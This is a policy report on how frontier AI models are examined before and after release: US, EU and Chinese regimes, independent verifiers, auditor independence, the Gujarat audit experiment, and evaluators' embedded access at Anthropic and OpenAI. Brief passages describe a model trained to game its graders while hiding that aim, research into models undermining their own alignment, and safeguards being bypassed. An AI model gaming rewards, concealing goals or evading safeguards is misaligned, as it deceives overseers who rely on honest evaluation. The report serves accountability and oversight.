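Under these agreements, a company gives CAISI access to a model before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has no legal power to stop a release, and a company could withdraw from its agreement.

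The government became more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks for months. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409. It established a classified framework for assessing models' cyber capabilities and a process for choosing "trusted partners" who can use frontier models early, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

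Participation is formally voluntary. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. But that same month, according to Mills, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards.

Export controls can make a launch impractical for a company with customers worldwide, even though they do not forbid sales to Americans. Letting a foreign employee in the US use controlled technology can also count as an export. Developers may therefore find it hard to refuse a voluntary test. In late July, when the framework was nearly final, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed "whether it is truly voluntary after all" among the open questions.

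Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. If it did, it could end the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased American models.

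Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalising this approach. A statute could make the system fairer by requiring public criteria and a decision that a court can review, but it could also weaken the system. Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft bill, which requires a court order, might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. Articles 91 and 92 let the office investigate a developer, and it has been able to enforce those articles since 2 August 2026.

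Suppose a developer concludes from the virus trial in the previous section that its model is below the 20-point threshold, and releases it. The AI Office thinks the trial was too small to support that conclusion and takes the following steps:

1. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, an informal stage in which the company can explain its tests and safeguards.
2. Under Article 91, it requests the raw results and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
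3. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
4. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
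5. If the evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts. Refusing access can lead to a fine.

Under the Code of Practice the developer picks its evaluators, but here the Commission does, which is important because it can ask for a test the developer would rather avoid. The main weakness is that the public may have been using the model for months by the time the office has requested documents, read them and arranged a larger trial. If the developer has released the weights, withdrawing the model will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

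It is unclear whether the AI Office has evaluated a model under Article 92 yet. The office has had this power for only about four months, and the article does not require it to announce an evaluation.

### China's assessment and filing system

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Such services include any general-purpose chatbot.

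The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. That office can question the model directly before passing the file to the national office. Though the law calls this a "filing", a company cannot in practice open a chatbot to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

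A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires the provider to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of these questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer. This last limit discourages providers from making a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

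The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other groups include discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. The standard also listed deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as risks that providers should pay attention to, but it did not specify a test for any of them.

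This pass mark makes sense for content, where a chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in ten may embarrass its owner. It would be useless for catastrophic risk, because a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus on one attempt in ten is unsafe when an attacker can ask again. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Of the regulatory systems covered here, China's has the firmest control over release, but its assessment would therefore show little about the dangers that worry American legislators.

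| System | Who tests | State approval before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet federal standards, and the Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Required | Proposal |
| Current US practice | CAISI, by agreement | Not required by law, but strong informal pressure | Voluntary |
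| EU AI Act | AI Office or its chosen experts | Not required | In force |
| China | The provider or a contractor, then the regulator | Required in practice | In force |

### State or private examiners

Representatives Trahan and Obernolte argued for private examiners (IVOs) when they published their June draft. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes IVOs as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technologies as the laboratories. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also cites industry specialists' expertise and greater capacity. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, says that "freezing" perfect rules will not work because the technology moves faster than any law.

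Third Way's *Check Before Launch* compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the US government vets before they reach the public. Third Way wants mandatory vetting but concedes that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. If five developers each released six models a year, CAISI would have $500,000 per model, even if it spent its whole budget on assessments. METR used computing credits worth nearly that much on the Hugging Face investigation.

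More money would fix part of this problem. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, far below what a leading laboratory pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also recommends competitive pay and the power to hire directly.

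Private examiners would not necessarily be faster either. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a private system would have to be built "from scratch", and that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be both faster and more independent. The argument for private examiners gets stronger if the number of developers grows, or if Congress requires testing without funding the testers. In the second case, the institute warns, the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out.

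Governments have a clear advantage in testing for dangers that involve secret information. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, using classified knowledge that a private evaluator normally could not see. But secrecy also makes the government's tests hard to check. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". When an assessment is classified, the public has to place much the same faith in the government. Publishing the criteria and a short verdict would reduce this problem without revealing how to build a weapon.

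The risk of political pressure is the best reason to keep testers somewhat independent of the government. Third Way complains that the White House "ultimately calls the shots" on releases, case by case. An administration could punish companies it dislikes or approve a favoured company's unsafe model. Licensing private examiners only partly solves this, because the government could pressure them by threatening to withdraw their licences.

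Industry can influence either kind of examiner. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI regulator that lacked its own experts could depend on developers in the same way. CAISI has a further difficulty because the Commerce Department has also asked it to defend American AI companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

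The MONITOR Act has the advantage of separating testing from the approval decision. If the regulator refused a model for political reasons after the IVO found it safe, the developer could take the IVO's report to court. Congress could also question the regulator for approving a model in which the IVO had found serious faults. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Department would both run the tests and decide whether to block the model, so a company disputing the decision would have to set its own evidence against the government's. That may be unavoidable for biological and nuclear tests, but a second examiner could repeat most others.

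## Who may act as examiner and who pays

Most of these rules let the developer choose and pay its own examiner, which gives an examiner that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Legislators have tried to limit this problem by banning some financial ties, requiring competence and, in some bills, licensing examiners. The best experiment on the question, from a pollution-audit scheme in India, suggests that such safeguards can fail when a company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

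### The conditions in Illinois

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.

This competence test is fairly easy to pass. An accounting firm that hired two safety researchers as consultants on an earlier job might meet it, because the Act does not require experience auditing a frontier developer. No state body checks an auditor's qualifications in advance.

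The Act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but other ties are harder to classify. For example, a firm might charge a developer $2 million for the audit and also sell it $20 million of consulting. US rules for the auditors of listed companies treat investments and business relationships separately, so a court might decide the consulting contract is not a financial interest. The audit fee would not depend on the result, but the firm might still worry about losing the larger contract.

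The Act is also unclear about whether its ban covers individual members of the audit team. A former employee who still owns $3 million of the developer's shares could perhaps join the team, because the ban applies to "the third party", meaning the firm. The audit report would have to disclose the conflict.

An auditor may serve the same developer for any number of years, and a developer does not have to explain why it changed auditors. Listed US companies, by contrast, must report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the former one. In Illinois, a developer could drop an auditor after a critical report, and the public might notice only that a different auditor had signed the next report.

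### The federal licence

The July FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House has almost the same rules for compliance auditors. An IVO, which judges whether safeguards are adequate, would also need a federal licence. It would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would check corrective action, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every element of the plan adequate.

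Applicants would also have to demonstrate their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Licensed IVOs would report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. It is unclear how an IVO could demonstrate independence if all its income came from the developers it assessed. For IVOs, the bill does not repeat the ban on payment that depends on results, so the Under Secretary would have to add one by regulation.

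The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, its methods became obsolete, or a change compromised its independence. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if the IVO broke its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or failed in its legal duties.

Under another, much harsher ground for revocation, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. Suppose an IVO approves a filter after careful testing, and two months later someone finds a way past it that no expert had considered. On a literal reading, the IVO could lose its licence even if the developer repaired the filter at once. The rule gives IVOs a strong reason to report every weakness they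 find, but it could also remove a competent examiner from a market that has only two or three.

### Immunity from lawsuits

The July bill would protect a licensed IVO from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products for health emergencies. Under that definition, the IVO must have intended a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh any benefit.

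The injured person would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents before it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

Suppose an IVO carelessly overlooks a gap in a filter, and an attacker then uses the model to kill 200 people. The immunity would prevent the families from suing the IVO, but not the developer. If the IVO had taken a bribe to hide the gap, the families could sue it too. A bank that lost $3 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO in either case, because the exception does not cover property.

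The argument for immunity is that an IVO's possible liability is far larger than its fees. If an IVO earned $10 million a year from a client and a court held it responsible for a tenth of a $10 billion loss, it would owe $1 billion, or a hundred years of fees. Few insurers would cover that, and a small nonprofit might refuse the work. An IVO that feared such a judgment might also object to every model, or qualify its reports so heavily that they were useless.

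The argument against immunity is that liability is one of the few reasons an examiner has to resist a client that pays it. The threat of lawsuits makes a firm keep good records and turn down work it cannot do properly. Without that threat, victims of a careless assessment bear a loss that the IVO might have prevented, and they may go uncompensated if the developer goes bankrupt. The remaining sanction, losing the licence, may not deter a firm that earns most of its money elsewhere.

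A cap on damages would answer much of the first argument while keeping some of the deterrent. Germany, for example, caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence. Congress could set a similar cap for IVOs, with an exception for gross negligence. The July bill's immunity goes further than the shortage of insurance requires, particularly where it protects an IVO that deliberately hides a danger to property.

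### California's auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI examiners on 9 September 2026. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both. Neither law requires a developer to hire an examiner.

The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as IVOs. The federal bill's examiners are also called IVOs, but their role is different, because under SB 813 an auditor can work without the designation. An analysis written for the California Assembly described the IVOs in an earlier version of SB 813 as "super-auditors". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from its client's control. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on its findings.

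AB 1405's register becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029 for anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text, which has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois Act:

- Auditors may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not audit a system or process that they materially helped to design or run.
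- A firm may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the past 12 months.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.

An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead.

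The register may at first have little effect on frontier developers. A covered audit checks controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", so a test of a model's biological knowledge would probably not count. An Illinois audit probably would not count either, since auditors are asked on the registration form which California laws they work under, and California does not yet require frontier audits.

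The business group BSA objected that California was building an auditing regime before standards were ready. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. But auditing firms may not train staff until they know which qualifications the state will require, which is a reason to start the register before the first compulsory audits.

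### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The state's safeguards resembled those in the AI proposals and were stricter in places. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

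The system still worked badly. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator asked researchers in 2009 to help reform the market.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the two-year experiment that followed. It included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 plants into a reformed system and left 240 under the old one, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The reform had four parts:

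- **Random assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment:** a common fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that plants paid under the old system.
- **Back-checks:** independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

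Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), with the largest improvements at the dirtiest plants.

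Because the researchers introduced the reform as a package, they could not measure each part's effect separately, though they found some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks deter little if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

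### What carries over to frontier AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and nobody has shown that AI examiners falsify their findings as Gujarat's auditors did. But the conflict of interest is the same, and it may be stronger for AI examiners, because an examiner with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

Central payment would be easy to copy. A regulator could collect $10 million a year from each of five developers and hire the examiners itself. The fee would be about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the July FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for very large developers. Among the current proposals, California's ASSURE Act comes closest to the Gujarat model because the state would assign the evaluators.

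Back-checks would also work for anything a second team can repeat. In the earlier audit example, a second auditor could recheck 48 of the 240 commitments. A laboratory could rerun a capability test if the developer had kept the exact version of the model. The July bill's ad hoc assessments could serve as back-checks, but IVOs, unlike Gujarat's auditors, would not face a known, regular chance of being checked.

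Paying examiners for accuracy does not work well when they are judging catastrophic risk. A second engineer can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but no instrument can show whether a model's yearly chance of contributing to a pandemic is above 0.2%. If two independent verification organisations (IVOs) disagreed, a regulator would not know which one had earned the bonus for accuracy.

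Random assignment is also awkward in such a small market. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year. With five developers and perhaps four capable examiners, a lottery could assign a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks, and every examiner would soon have confidential information about several rival developers. A regulator could instead deliberately match examiners to developers for a fixed term of perhaps three years. Developers still couldn't shop for a lenient examiner or dismiss a strict one, which was probably the lottery's main benefit.

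The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce, because Gujarat's regulator was already willing to punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because bad readings could have expensive consequences.

### The examiners available in 2026

Few organisations have examined frontier models from the inside. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and the private groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular). Transluce, Gray Swan and Redwood Research also do some of this work. Accounting and certification firms have many more staff, but their expertise is mostly in checking records and controls.

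The specialist groups are small. METR, for example, lists 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leaders. Its *Updates* page lists eight reviews and tests of particular companies' models or systems between March and early November 2026, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study that also included internal models at Google and Meta.

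Money is no longer METR's main constraint, at least for now. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies it examines. Illinois has not specified whether such credit is a financial interest. A developer could put pressure on an unpaid examiner by threatening to withdraw the credit.

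Donor funding seems to leave examiners room to criticize developers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But a developer can still have some control over an examiner that refuses fees. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. Donors also have their own priorities, and METR's stated concern about losing control of AI could lead a developer to suspect it of looking too hard for danger.

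A commercial examiner can share an investor with a developer. Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, co-led an $80 million funding round for the examiner Irregular in 2025. The Illinois ban covers stakes that an auditor and a developer hold in each other, but does not explicitly cover shared investors.

People also move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the research centre where METR began, and then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI before founding AVERI.

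Some of this movement of staff between companies and examiners is useful, because a former insider knows where a company keeps its evidence and which questions its staff would rather avoid. But examiners may also be judging old colleagues or possible employers. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR competes directly with the laboratories for staff, so long bans on moving between them would shrink an already small workforce. A 12-month ban on examining a former employer is a reasonable compromise, especially if the examiner must also sell any shares in that company.

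### Demand in 2027 and 2028

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The table estimates the work if the rules cover the five American developers that probably meet the thresholds, except where it gives another number.

| Source of demand | Status | Start | Approximate work per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | End of 2026 | An auditor for each of six companies |
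| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Already in operation | 32 outside tests |
| Illinois | Law | January 2028 | 5 audits |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Proposal | 2027 at the earliest | 15 to 20 evaluations and 5 audits |
| July FRONTIER Act | Proposal | At least a year after enactment | 5 audits and at least 10 IVO reports |

The European figure assumes that the four signatories among the five developers each release two major models a year and need an outside test for each of the Code's four named risks. It would be lower if developers used the Code's exceptions. Some of the other work overlaps, since one audit might satisfy several laws.

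If an Illinois audit takes six people four months, five audits would need ten people working for a year, which accounting firms could manage with some specialist help. If each European test takes three people two months, 32 tests would need 16 people for a year. That is feasible overall, but a biologist cannot fill in for a security researcher, so shortages are likely in particular fields.

Continuing assessment would need far more people. A standing team of ten for each of the five developers would require 50, twice METR's technical staff, and ten may be too few. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. The July bill would delay the duty until an IVO has capacity. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year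 on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

The states have timed their rules less carefully. Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before California's register opens. Developers will therefore probably choose the first compulsory auditors before any state has approved their qualifications. While examiners are scarce, a good one can refuse a difficult client. As more examiners enter the market, developers will find it easier to shop for a lenient one, and the rules on who chooses and pays them will matter more.

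## Access, confidentiality and publication

Illinois entitles auditors to the documents they need, but developers can require them to read those documents on site without taking notes. The developer may also redact the audit report before state officials receive it. The July FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems, and would let the federal government read the full report of an independent verification organisation (IVO). Anthropic and OpenAI already let outside researchers work inside the company, but keep some control over what those researchers publish.

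### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an examiner can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer claims, and whether the claims are consistent | Exact test conditions and any results the developer left out |
| Ordinary use of the model | How the product behaves and whether simple attacks get past its filters | What the model can do without filters, and any models in internal use |
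| A version without safeguards | The model's dangerous abilities | Whether staff followed the safety plan |
| Internal records | When the developer ran its tests and what it knew at the time | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Disagreements, pressure to hurry and unrecorded exceptions | What staff do not know or will not discuss |
| Weights and training data | Why a model behaves as it does, including some hidden tendencies | How the company makes decisions |

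The most useful kind of access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In the audit example, employees used a model before its biological-weapons test had finished. An auditor could not learn this from the weights but would see it immediately in the server logs. The research director had recorded no exception, so the auditor would have to interview staff to find out why employees were allowed to start early.

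Access to weights and training data matters more when a model may have a flaw that its behaviour conceals. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, and to hide this aim. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much the access helped, and an accidental flaw might be harder to find than a planted one.

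### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels range from an audit of one system over a fixed period to continuous checking that would catch a company trying to deceive its auditor.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Baseline for frontier AI generally |
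| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidence | Research and early pilots, because it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would expose deliberate concealment | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor | Research and early pilots, because it is not yet feasible |

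AAL-1 corresponds to best practice as of the paper's date, January 2026. METR's 10-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 through an API probably did not exceed AAL-1. METR's later work inside Anthropic had access closer to AAL-2 but covered only one kind of risk.

Ruling out deception is hard because a developer could give the auditor one model to test and sell another. The auditor could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the fingerprint of the model that serves customers. But the developer's own computers would report the second fingerprint, so the auditor would also need hardware that the developer could not tamper with. Checking that a company has no secret training run is even harder, because the auditor would have to account for all the company's computing power.

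### What the laws let examiners see

| | Illinois audit | July FRONTIER audit | July FRONTIER assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff and systems | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on note-taking and copying | Allowed | Allowed | Only if reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Report must disclose limits on access | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois Act entitles an auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under it. Logs and test results are clearly materials, but an interview with the research director probably is not. An auditor could argue that it needs the interview because its report must explain the reasons for any material deviation. The developer could reply that the Act grants access only to materials and offer a written explanation instead.

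The July bill before the U.S. House of Representatives avoids this dispute by listing "personnel" and "systems" for both the compliance audit and the IVO's assessment. It also requires access to be "timely", a word missing from the Illinois clause. An Illinois developer that took four months to find a log might therefore still argue that it had granted access.

The Illinois Act lets developers restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and require auditors to work on site. Developers have good reason to stop auditors from taking away the details of a biological-weapons test. But the Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the American accounting profession's standards require them to document their evidence and keep the file for at least five years. That is hard to do without taking notes or keeping copies. One solution would be to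 store the auditor's working papers on the developer's premises, in an archive that only the auditor can change.

The July bill allows the same restrictions on compliance auditors but gives IVOs more protection. An IVO must keep its unredacted report and the supporting materials for at least five years, so a developer could hardly forbid it to retain evidence. If the developer refused to let the IVO question the research director, and this materially limited the assessment, the IVO would have to disclose the refusal in its report. An Illinois report must describe the "nature of the information reviewed", but need not list what the auditor requested but did not receive.

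### What the state and the public receive

When an Illinois developer publishes its redacted audit report, it must add a high-level summary and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The grounds for redaction, which include trade secrets and public safety, are the same as in California. In the audit example, the developer could probably remove the names of the organisms in the biological test. It would be harder to justify removing the dates when employees used the model, because those dates show that the developer broke a promise and don't reveal any technical secrets.

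The agency and the attorney general can request access to the report, but the developer can redact their copy too. Another clause exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" either office, along with any auditor's working papers that reach them. The Act gives officials no routine way to demand these documents, but the drafters evidently expected the state to hold them sometimes, perhaps because a developer had volunteered them or the attorney general had obtained them in a lawsuit.

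The main regular check on the developer's redactions is therefore the next year's audit. Its auditor is entitled to the unredacted report and can say if the developer had no lawful ground for a redaction, but that finding might come a year late, and the developer could also redact the new report.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish its compliance audit in much the same way, but would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it redacted. Another clause would let the Under Secretary and the US attorney general see a redacted copy on request. Together, the clauses seem to give the Under Secretary the full audit automatically, while the attorney general may get only the redacted one.

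The government would have a much clearer right to an IVO's report, which the Under Secretary would receive in full at the same time as the developer. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could also demand the supporting materials.

Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could request a review of any redaction in the public copy that they considered too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide whether the redaction was lawful, and could read the full report in private. Journalists and members of the public could not request a review, and the bill exempts the report from the Freedom of Information Act.

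The bill would also let a developer redact information to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". This could cover the most important findings, since a safety filter is a risk-prevention mechanism. If an IVO found that users could defeat the filter by rephrasing a request, the developer would have good reason to hide the successful wording until it had repaired the filter, but much less reason to hide that the filter failed. The bill allows only "reasonably necessary" redactions, which supports this distinction, but the Under Secretary would have to enforce it.

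### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

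METR's first assessment under close access began before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 28 person-weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

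METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

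Access to private documents also showed how close one of Anthropic's judgements had been. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

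METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to keep secret. Anthropic had promised to keep the redactions narrow, but they covered most of METR's most informative evidence. The risk of helping competitors may justify withholding that evidence from the public, but not from a public official bound to secrecy.

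Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report, and the company declined on the grounds that publication could help other AI developers. Byrne replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of 4 December, that this did not rule out "confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee", and asked for a copy by 11 December. The July FRONTIER Act would give the US government, but not foreign parliaments, a right to an IVO's full report.

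An examiner can make a company's influence on a report visible, as METR (2026) did in an earlier review. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR published both versions, with an appendix on the review process and the differences between them.

### The assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact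 confidential information and request delays.

Two of the assessors have described their work in some detail:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working within OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group plans to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. It will look for this in training, in evaluations and in internal use, and will also study whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.
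- **Transluce** has a six-week pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception and manipulation.

If these pilots started when the groups announced them, Transluce would finish in late December and Apollo in mid-March 2027. Full findings are therefore unlikely before those dates.

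NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker commitment.

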